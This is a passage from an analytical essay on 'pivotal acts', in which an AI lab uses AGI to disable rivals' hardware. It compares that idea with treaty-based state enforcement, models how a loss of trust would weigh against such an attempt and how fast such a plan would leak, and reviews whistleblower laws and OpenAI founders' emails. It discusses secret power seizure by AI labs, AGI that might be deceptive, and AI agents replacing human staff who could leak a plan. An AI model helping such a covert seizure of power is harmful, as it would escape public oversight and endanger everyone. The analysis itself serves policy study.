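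Bensinger rejected this account of his views. He expected AGI to arrive suddenly because it is an invention, and an invention goes from not working to working at some particular time. He also thought general intelligence would be useful almost everywhere at once, since the thinking needed for physics overlaps so much with the thinking needed for chemistry and biology. If AGI became very dangerous very quickly, someone would have to respond quickly, so the need for a pivotal act was a conclusion from these beliefs rather than a separate assumption. He compared a pivotal act to the specific key that opens a specific lock, and did not see it as a desperate gamble.

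Kulveit thought that acts planned as pivotal acts had only about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, which he described as "one or two bits" more extreme than Bensinger's 10%. Each bit halves the odds, so one bit lowers a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to about 5% (1 to 18), and two bits lower it to about 3% (1 to 36).

The two figures measure slightly different things, though. Bensinger's 10% was the chance an imagined skeptic gave to a pivotal act being *necessary*. Kulveit was estimating the chance that a planned act would be *the solution*, which requires somebody to attempt it and succeed. Someone could consistently believe that a pivotal act was 10% likely to be necessary and only 3% likely to be the solution.

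Bensinger thought that most of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act. If the future went well, he gave only about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process would be the reason. He suggested that each side publicly take the other's approach seriously while saying how unlikely it thought that approach was to work. Kulveit was less worried about stigma than Bensinger. He agreed that the wider world would be suspicious of many pivotal acts if it paid attention, but thought that LessWrong readers were instead prejudiced against gentler proposals, which they dismissed as unworkable or too optimistic.

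### A bad plan and its alternatives

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai opposed MIRI's old plan to build a Friendly AI. Dai argued that most people would not have trusted MIRI to do it if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules. Dai also objected that MIRI was relying on its own controversial philosophy, that a small team could easily miss hidden safety problems, and that the plan would have given that team the power to alter or destroy the world. Dai added that the plan encouraged others to join the race and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention and money.

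Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took the other side in a comment that he described as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He had always understood the argument for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. To refute that argument, a critic has to name an alternative and compare it with the plan. Listing the plan's faults isn't enough, because its supporters already accept them. Byrnes said the same applied to a pivotal act with a more limited AI.

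Byrnes then compared MIRI building superintelligence with governments building it together, in an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He thought the international project would be a more ethical procedure but expected its result to be no better than MIRI's, and probably much worse. In his view, the project would still use questionable philosophy and ignore hidden safety problems, and a few of its staff would probably end up in a position to seize enormous power. It would also still put the whole world at risk without the world's consent. If it waited for a global consensus, somebody else would build superintelligence first.

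Dai's alternative was to delay AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work on the problem. Byrnes doubted this would help. He thought existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them would probably reach the same outcome sooner.

Byrnes is right that the two plans must be compared, but they are not independent. If planning a pivotal act makes a treaty less likely, the planner can't first judge the treaty hopeless and then treat the lost trust as a minor extra drawback. Dai made a similar point about the calls for a pause. Byrnes doubted that MIRI's own plan to build an AI had sped up the race much, and guessed that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, had expected MIRI to fail. That is plausible, but the argument applies only to labs that nobody takes seriously.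 A leading lab with the same plan would be much more frightening.

There are also options between a treaty and an attack. A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked why the first group with a safe AGI couldn't use it to make everyone harder to hurt, for example by producing vaccines quickly or helping rivals reach agreements. The group could also promise to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, which would break fewer norms than shutting it down beforehand. The commenter later conceded that attackers often have the advantage and that less cautious projects might overtake the careful one. But if the defence held, the group could protect people without losing much of their trust.

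A group that used force would have to explain why anyone should trust it afterwards. Soares has argued that whoever performs a pivotal act should only end the acute risk period and leave the long-term questions to some process that allows for moral progress. He opposed one company or country fixing its values forever as strongly as most critics would. But the promise to hand over those questions would come from people who had just overridden everyone else, and Soares could offer little proof, beyond the good character of the researchers he knew, that they would keep it.

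A commenter on Critch's June post argued that a lab would simply follow its aligned AGI's advice. This argument depends on a similar kind of trust, and it also assumes that the advice would be good. A minimal system of the kind MIRI wanted might be able to design nanomachines but know little about people, so it would be bad at predicting how China might react to them. Dai has also warned in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that AIs may turn out to be much worse at strategy than at technology.

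If the adviser were good, it might recommend something gentle. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, another forum post, suggests that an aligned superintelligence should tell society about the dangers of AI, so that people voluntarily support serious regulation of AI and hardware. The post argues that the usual kind of pivotal act is really a social one, because it has to keep preventing humanity from doing something it very much wants to do, and melting chips is only one way to do that. On this view, the distrust would not fade after the attack, because the suppression would continue. The gentler act avoids this but requires people to believe the lab's AI, and they would have less reason to if they had caught the lab planning to attack its rivals.

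### How much the trust would have to be worth

A simple calculation can separate the loss of trust from the other costs of a pivotal act. It uses four quantities:

- *c* is the chance that humanity reaches safety through cooperation if trust stays intact
- *d* is that chance after exposure
- *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds if the lab gets to make it
- *k* is the chance that others expose the plan beforehand and prevent the attempt

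If the lab holds back, the chance of safety is *c*. If it plans an attempt, there is a chance *k* that exposure prevents it, leaving *d*. Otherwise the lab makes the attempt. Success brings safety, while failure exposes the lab and again leaves *d*. The overall chance of safety is then *kd* + (1 − *k*)[*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*], which simplifies to *d* + (1 − *k*)*s*(1 − *d*). So attempting beats restraint when

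(1 − *k*) · *s* · (1 − *d*) > *c* − *d*

The left-hand side is what the attempt adds, and the right-hand side is the loss of trust. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances.

| Chance through cooperation (*c*) | Chance after exposure (*d*) | Chance of exposure beforehand (*k*) | Success rate the attempt must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0% | 26% |
| 30% | 5% | 50% | 53% |
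| 30% | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| 30% | 5% | 80% | No success rate is enough |
| 5% | 1% | 50% | 8% |
| 5% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 1% | 80% | 20% |

If a plan had a 50% chance of leaking, someone who gives cooperation a 30% chance would want better than even odds that the plan would succeed. Someone who gives cooperation a 5% chance would accept about an 8% chance of success. The two could therefore reach opposite conclusions about an attempt with a 20% chance of success, even if they agreed on how likely the plan was to leak and that exposure would destroy most of the chance of cooperation.

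This is because a lab can't destroy more cooperation than there was to begin with. Whatever the value of *d*, the success rate needed is never more than *c*/(1 − *k*). With *c* at 5% and *k* at 50%, that limit is 10%, so it makes little difference to a pessimist whether exposure would damage cooperation or end it. It matters more to an optimist, who also has to worry much more about leaks. With *c* at 30% and *d* at 5%, even an attempt that was certain to work unless exposed would not be worth planning if the chance of exposure were above about 74%. For a pessimist, with *c* at 5% and *d* at 1%, that threshold is about 96%. The dispute therefore depends mostly on *c*, although *k* can settle it for people who have some hope of cooperation.

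Pessimism about cooperation doesn't justify an attempt by itself, because *s* might also be tiny. *AGI Ruin* is mostly about how hard it would be to align an AGI powerful enough for a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky thought researchers were not on course to do it. If cooperation had a 5% chance of success and an attempt had a 1% chance, restraint would still be better on the figures above. Supporters of pivotal acts therefore have to show both that cooperation is unlikely to work and that the lab's technical prospects are reasonably good.

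The model leaves out every other harm from a failed attempt, which could kill people, start a war or release the AI that the lab was trying to prevent. Each of these would raise the success rate needed to justify the attempt. The model also counts any successful attempt as complete safety, even if it left a few people in permanent control of everyone else. It assumes that all exposure does the same damage, although a leaked intention would probably do less than a failed attack. One simplification favours restraint instead. The model assumes that a lab that holds back keeps other people's trust, but the lab may still lose it through rumours or somebody else's plot.

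The lab would also have to estimate *s* for itself, in secret and under pressure. Dai pointed out in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that cryptographers have published security proofs that the whole field checked, only to find years later that an assumption was wrong. A small secretive team working on a harder problem should expect to miss more errors. Dai concluded that such a team could never be confident enough to act, so a cautious team would have no use for the plan and carrying it out would be reckless. The commenter who had defended going ahead with a thoroughly checked solution replied that an expert can sometimes know a system is secure, and did not think the world's distrust would necessarily be a reason to stop.

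Labs will also differ in their estimates of *c*. If several labs could make an attempt and disagreed only about the prospects for cooperation, the most pessimistic would be the first to think an attempt worthwhile. But a failure would reduce the chance of cooperation for all of them, including labs that had good reason to think it was 30%. A lab that is much more pessimistic than its peers should probably treat the difference as some evidence that it is wrong.

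## The view that only states and agreements should use such force

A lab that attacks its rivals gives up the trust it would need to cooperate with them, but governments could cooperate in using force. Some people who would never let an AI lab disable its competitors' hardware think states acting under an agreement may have to do much the same thing.

### Separating the power from its owner

Critch drew this distinction in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He accepts Idea A ("for Alright"), that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware quickly in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. The emergency might be an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. He rejects Idea B ("for Bad"), that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these weapons.

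He likes A because a weapon that only ruins hardware does less incidental damage than explosives or a brainwashing campaign. He thinks this reasonable preference also leads well-meaning people to B. He objects to B partly because a lab's intention to do it would cause racing and fear, but he also thinks the act itself would be dangerous. The lab would have its AGI carry out, or at least design, a huge intrusion on other people's property, and the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways nobody understood. A government that gave an AGI the same job would run the same risk. A avoids this risk only if people build the weapons without an AGI's help.

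Like the pivotal process, Idea A doesn't require everyone's consent, since one of the two emergencies Critch describes is a country's own AI project. Critch doesn't say which states or institutions would act for "humanity", or how they would decide.

Critch had originally called for "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and a commenter objected to the word "legitimate". The commenter wrote that critics of a new COVID test can say that it doesn't work, that it has side effects or that the regulator hasn't approved it, but that calling it "not legitimate" blurs these claims together, as if each implied the others. Critch called this his favourite feedback on the post and changed the wording to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". The objection also applies to the view that only states should use force against AI projects. Supporters who call state force legitimate might mean that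 states have people's consent, or only that people can usually predict what states will do.

### Lowering the risk without a decisive act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, doubted that anyone needed a decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, giving convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Presumably this means that if aligned systems had already fixed most insecure software and taken most of the easy profits, a rogue AI would find fewer computers to seize and less money to make. No single step would have to be pivotal, and a lab could do much of this without breaking any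 law.

Christiano also thought that states would be right to see a lab capable of a forcible pivotal act as a threat to their survival. Yudkowsky imagined such a lab using its overwhelming power for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers, but the same power would let it dictate a new world order. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be, how effectively governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan was.

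Christiano wasn't especially hopeful about governments. He agreed that "don't build powerful AI systems" was a difficult policy, because it needed a kind of international coordination that had often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. COVID had made him less confident that humanity would respond well to the challenge. But he still gave restrictions on powerful computers a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gave to human survival by any route. Yudkowsky's figure already includes survival through a pivotal act, so if Christiano is right, governments are more likely to restrict computers than a pivotal act is to save humanity. The comparison isn't quite fair, since humanity could still die even with the restrictions in place.

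Christiano's alternative depends on AI improving gradually, so that many useful systems exist before any system can overpower everyone. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who disagrees with him on this, has pointed out that pivotal acts make more sense if progress is sudden, because one actor might then have a transformative AI while nobody else was close, and that AI's actions would determine the future. Kosoy finds fairly sudden progress plausible but shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which she thinks carries too many assumptions and tends to turn discussion into unproductive political arguments. She prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI.

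Her term keeps the technical requirement that somebody align an AI capable enough to run the system, but it doesn't specify what the system would look like or who would own it. A company could probably defend its own customers' machines within existing law. If it disabled a rogue AI on somebody else's computers without a government's authorisation, it would be back to Idea B.

### A draft treaty with force behind it

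The most detailed proposal for giving this power to states comes from MIRI, which once expected an AGI developer to end the acute risk period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, sets out a full treaty with commentary on each article. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until people can do it safely, which might take decades.

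The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier AI development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused but nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the rules to apply everywhere.

The draft limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform.

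| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The ban would have covered some models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

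Owners would also have to move large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could still cheat by training on a small hidden cluster, but the training would be very slow.

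These limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need approval. The draft therefore bans research that brings ASI closer, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The United States and China would also each gather their own intelligence, so that neither had to take the other's word.

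If a country or company broke the rules, members would normally start with measures like sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. Members could use them against countries that had never joined or had left.

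Critch condemned some of these methods when a lab planned to use them. The draft, however, requires a state that uses them to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and forbids it to use the operation to take territory or change a government. A country could therefore know in advance what would put its data centres at risk, and avoid doing it.

### What makes force lawful

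Yudkowsky now treats this predictability as the main difference between lawful and unlawful force. He explained why in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), published that April after two attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house and that gunfire followed within three days. Yudkowsky condemned the violence and restated his case for a treaty.

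He wrote that in a country that works well, force comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes can expect not to be shot. The laws may be terribly unjust, but people who live under them can at least avoid the violence. This defence doesn't depend on consent, because a country that rejected the treaty would still be safe from airstrikes as long as it didn't try to build a superintelligence.

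He also argued that private violence would not work. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips. A data centre in another country could produce the same deadly system. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, since everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compared an attacker to a parent who kills puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer.

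This is a good argument against throwing a Molotov cocktail, but supporters of a pivotal act could agree with all of it, because a pivotal act is supposed to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. Yudkowsky's point about predictability applies to them better, because a lab planning a surprise adds a source of force that nobody knew to avoid. He concluded that only force "that has the shape of law" could solve the problem. Taken literally, that rules out a pivotal act by a lab. But in the essay he never discusses such acts or explicitly renounces what he wrote about them in 2022.

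A commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but doubted that force used by states always belongs in the first category. In the English Civil War, the commenter argued, Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king was violating, and it didn't matter which of them had been the established authority. States can also be capricious. For example, if a government secretly ordered a lab to disable every foreign data centre, the victims would have no more warning than if the lab had acted alone. So it isn't enough for the actor to be a state; it would also have to act under rules that other countries already knew.

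### Who would enforce the treaty, and on whom

When Critch proposed his "AI immune system" in 2022, Yudkowsky asked whether the "world global dictatorship" needed to run it would use drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He also asked who would control the drones and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its own citizens.

The MIRI draft is much less vague than Critch's proposal. In it, the United States and China run the system and monitor large clusters of chips, not every computer in the world. A country that refuses to comply faces sanctions and then perhaps attacks on its hardware, but the draft forbids using either to overthrow the country's leaders.

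Such force is still frightening when states use it. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want diplomats to tell it to shut the data centre down or lose it to a strike with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think the possibility should stop the coalition.

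He was so blunt because, he argued, wars have started when one side failed to understand what would make the other fight. He gave Hitler's invasion of Poland and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as possible examples. A threat to bomb data centres works best if everyone hears it and nobody has to carry it out. A lab planning to melt its rivals' chips needs secrecy, since anyone who hears of the plan can prepare for it or try to stop it. The treaty is therefore meant to work partly through the kind of exposure that would ruin a surprise pivotal act.

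It is harder to say who would restrain the enforcers. The agreement is governed by an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so either country could block inspections of its own suspicious sites. A member of the agreement can attack another country's hardware first and face the council's review afterwards, but the United States and China could each presumably stop the council from condemning their own attacks. The two countries could also amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations.

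Brazil or India might well see this as two powers policing everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects which countries matter most in AI, and that the council could admit more members. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI hardware and track researchers, but they consider the alternative worse. A private company might build a superintelligence with little oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

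Yudkowsky now has to answer the charge of dictatorship himself. He pointed out that an ordinary international regime greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a tyrannical world government could keep every country from getting them. He can reasonably say that Critch's emitters would have had to monitor far more equipment than the treaty covers, but this holds only while dangerous training needs a lot of chips. Slowing the spread also isn't enough for ASI, because the treaty would fail if anyone built even one. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues note.

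For most countries the treaty still seems less frightening than a pivotal act, because they could read the rules and would lose little by following them. A government determined to build the most advanced AI might fear the treaty more, because it would know that the United States and China had missiles but could doubt that any lab could melt its chips.

### Former supporters of pivotal acts as treaty advocates

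A suspicious official might notice that some of the people asking for this treaty once thought an AGI developer should stop everyone else. Their methods have changed more than their goal. The official might wonder whether they would return to the older plan if the treaty failed, or whether they secretly hope a lab they like will escape the rules.

Yudkowsky's public position gives little support to the second suspicion. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he told the New York Times that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better than the rest of the field and OpenAI's management noticeably worse, but that the law should treat them all the same. He would call his 2025 book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty. The draft gives MIRI no part in running the system, and the American and Chinese governments would check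 compliance themselves. They would need much less trust in MIRI than in a lab that promised to use its AGI for one limited purpose.

There is some evidence that people are willing to listen. *Announcing*, a mid-2026 update from MIRI, reports that The Hill published an article by MIRI calling on the US government to lead a global halt. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted a debate that included Soares, and ended it by declaring support for a treaty banning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum on AI and international cooperation on April 30, though he said that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat. The forum took place a few weeks after the attacks on Altman's home, which the update does not mention.

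Yudkowsky's account of advising politicians is more direct evidence. They asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, and he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. He thought it plausible that his words had made a difference, which surprised him.

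MIRI and its co-founder chose to report these successes, which don't show whether Tyson, Sanders or the politicians had ever heard of pivotal acts. Those people may trust MIRI despite its history, or they may not know that history.

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He complains that some critics have since quoted him as calling for people to bomb or even "nuke" data centres, and that others took the proposal for a disguised incitement to unlawful violence. The old discussions of melting every GPU could do a treaty's advocates more harm than this open call for state enforcement, because critics wouldn't have to misquote those discussions.

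## Whether a plan would stay secret, and how others react to suspicion

A lab could avoid losing most of this trust if nobody learned what it was planning. Critch thought rivals would find out, partly because staff change jobs, but he didn't estimate how likely this was. The likelihood depends on how many people know about the plan, how long they know about it, and how often people who know a secret reveal it.

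### How fast a secret leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a simple model of whether a secret will stay secret. Grimes used it to argue that if NASA had faked the Moon landings, or drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, someone would have talked long ago. The same formula applies to any group with a secret.

Suppose *N* people know the secret, and each has the same small chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes uses this as the rate at which leaks arrive, and assumes that they arrive independently and that one is enough to expose everything. The chance *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

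*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

For a small group over a few years, this is almost the same as multiplying *p* by *N* and *t*.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American secrets that came out: PRISM, the National Security Agency's mass collection of internet data; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for *p*. For PRISM, with up to 30,000 people and six years, this gave about 4 leaks per million people per year. For the FBI, with 500 people and six years, it gave about 245 per million, some 60 times as many.

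At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. About 1,250 could keep it for ten. Grimes didn't apply the model to AI labs, but the formula gives these chances that a lab's plan would leak within five years:

| People who know | At the lowest leak rate | At the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
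| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 86% |

The table assumes that the number of people who know never changes, but people who leave a lab still remember the plan. If 50 people know at the start, and each year ten leave and ten others replace them, 100 people know after five years. At the highest leak rate, this turnover raises the chance of exposure from 6% to about 9%. The chance might be higher still, since people who have left have less to lose by talking.

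Readers found a mistake in the paper within days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for constant risk in cases where the risk changed. In some of his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the changing risk over time. The version for a constant number of conspirators was already correct, and Grimes (2021) used it again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

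The estimates of *p* are a bigger problem. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could get a general leak rate from three cases when one had a rate more than 50 times those of the other two. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that nobody had published any estimates before, so three were an improvement. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, rejected Grimes's argument altogether and thought there were good reasons to believe that at least some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail.

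All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, since kept secrets can't appear in the data. His estimate therefore probably overstates how often people leak. Grimes acknowledged this possibility, but thought he had more than offset it by counting far too many people as conspirators. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them had known, the leak rate per person would be 100 times as high. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

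The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as a cloud provider that might notice strange computing jobs or a foreign intelligence service that might get into the lab's email. And it assumes that people leak independently, but a lab could choose only its most loyal staff for the plan, or lose the whole team's loyalty after one bad decision.

Still, the model gives little support to the idea that a plan would almost certainly leak. Even at the highest leak rate, about 600 people would have to know about the plan for its chance of exposure within five years to reach 50%, the figure used in an earlier calculation in this account. A dozen committed people might well keep quiet, but they would struggle to build something that could disable other people's data centres without their colleagues asking what it was for.

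### Where an employee could report a plan

Insiders exposed all three of the secrets Grimes studied. At least one of them, Frederic Whitehurst, first tried to raise the problem internally, writing several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997. The scandal became public in 1998. Laws that protect whistleblowers should make leaks more likely, though nobody has measured by how much.

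California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Senior managers normally receive summaries of the reports, but the law makes an exception for any manager accused in one. That exception matters for a pivotal act because the people planning it might well be running the company.

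The law fits a pivotal act rather badly in other ways. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer building the attack might not qualify. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as an incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The AI must also escape control, help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a lab's leaders closely supervised their AI while it wrecked a rival's data centre, they could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight and so fell outside the definition.

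An employee in California could fall back on an older and broader state law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime, such as hacking into a competitor's computers. Neither law lists journalists among the people an employee can safely tell, so someone who trusted neither the company nor the government would still take a considerable risk by speaking out.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. Anonymity was the main safeguard at first, because the EU's general rules against punishing whistleblowers were not due to cover the Act until August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. An employee could reasonably report a secret plan to use such a model as a weapon, but might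 find it hard to show that an intention alone broke the rules.

These laws mostly help people report preparations, which leave documents and computer records that an official can check. Someone who reports only that the chief executive talked at dinner about melting the world's chips gives an investigator much less evidence.

### When AI replaces the people who might leak

In the model, secrecy depends most on how many people know, and a lab could reduce that number by giving the work to AI. Ten people with a thousand capable AI agents might manage what once took a thousand engineers, which would leave far fewer people who could tell their families about it.

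Anthropic discusses this danger in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its AI model Claude to think and behave. It argues that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI can do their work, that check disappears. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such a plan would need, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

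Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by considering whether the people involved are using methods widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A secret plan to disable competitors' computers does badly on all three. The constitution also absolutely prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and from helping with seriously damaging cyberattacks. It warns Claude to suspect manipulation if it becomes persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good. Arguments for a unilateral pivotal act are often arguments for giving one group such power.

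These are good rules for preventing a pivotal act, but outsiders can't rely on them completely. Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, but this may not fully work. The constitution applies to Claude models for general use, and Anthropic has said some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic could also rewrite it. Rules that Anthropic wrote and enforces would probably not reassure a rival that already feared the company.

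Claude's refusal would not expose the plan either. Anthropic thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough for it to report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, and asks it to basically rule this out for now. This is sensible in most situations, because an AI that wrongly accused its users of crimes could do a lot of harm. But it also means that an AI worker should have what Grimes would call a leak rate close to zero. Claude might make a secret plan harder to carry out, but other people would learn of the plan only if a human talked.

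### Fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Secrecy would also protect a lab less if other people suspected the lab anyway. The early history of OpenAI shows what can happen when AI developers suspect each other, although no pivotal act was involved. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published a selection of its founders' private emails while Musk, a co-founder, was suing it. The lawsuit made more of their emails public. Grimes's model leaves out exposure through a court case, which doesn't require anyone to betray a confidence or make a mistake.

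The emails begin in May 2015, when Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google, which already owned the leading AGI lab, DeepMind, to do it first. A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the new lab's technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Musk agreed to all of this.

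OpenAI launched that December. Greg Brockman, another founder, had hoped it would be a neutral group that got people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. But the founders were already competing hard with DeepMind. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff huge offers to stop the project, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised the salary of each founding team member by $100,000.

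Two months later, in an exchange about pay, Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He advised offering even more to get the best people.

By September 2017, the founders were planning a company that could raise far more money, and Musk wanted to run it. He proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but said this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence once it had 16 members. On September 20, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told him that they no longer trusted the arrangement. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create one at DeepMind, so they thought it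 made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

They thought Musk might be sincere when he told them he didn't want to control the final AGI. But during the negotiations he had shown them that absolute control was very important to him, and they expected him to keep it as the company got closer to AGI, even if he didn't intend to now. People would have the same doubt about a lab that promised to hand over its power after a pivotal act, because success might change the lab's intentions.

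Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Sutskever and Brockman had also questioned Altman's motives in the same email, and according to a message that came out later in the lawsuit, Altman had lost a lot of trust in them. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

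The founders' fear that Hassabis might become a dictator helped to create a second AGI lab. Other founders later feared the same of Musk, which helped to break up the lab's leadership, and Musk eventually founded a third lab. This is close to what Critch predicted rivals would do if they feared a lab's intentions, although these emails contain no evidence that Hassabis planned to rule anyone.

The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other, but weaker evidence of why they acted. OpenAI published them to defend itself in court, choosing which ones to include and blacking out some passages. The 2017 quarrel was also about shares and who would be chief executive. Musk has said he also founded OpenAI because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Someone who thought Google careless might start a rival lab without fearing a dictatorship. Ambition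 could explain a lot too, since most of the founders seem to have believed they were the right people to build AGI. The emails therefore can't show that OpenAI would never have existed without the fear of DeepMind, only that this fear was sincere enough for Sutskever and Brockman to risk a very valuable partnership.

By January 2018, Brockman thought that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI would have to put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice, and make clear that it wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. Suspicion alone could do a lot of harm to a lab that depends this much on its reputation.

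### Whether MIRI's plan started the race

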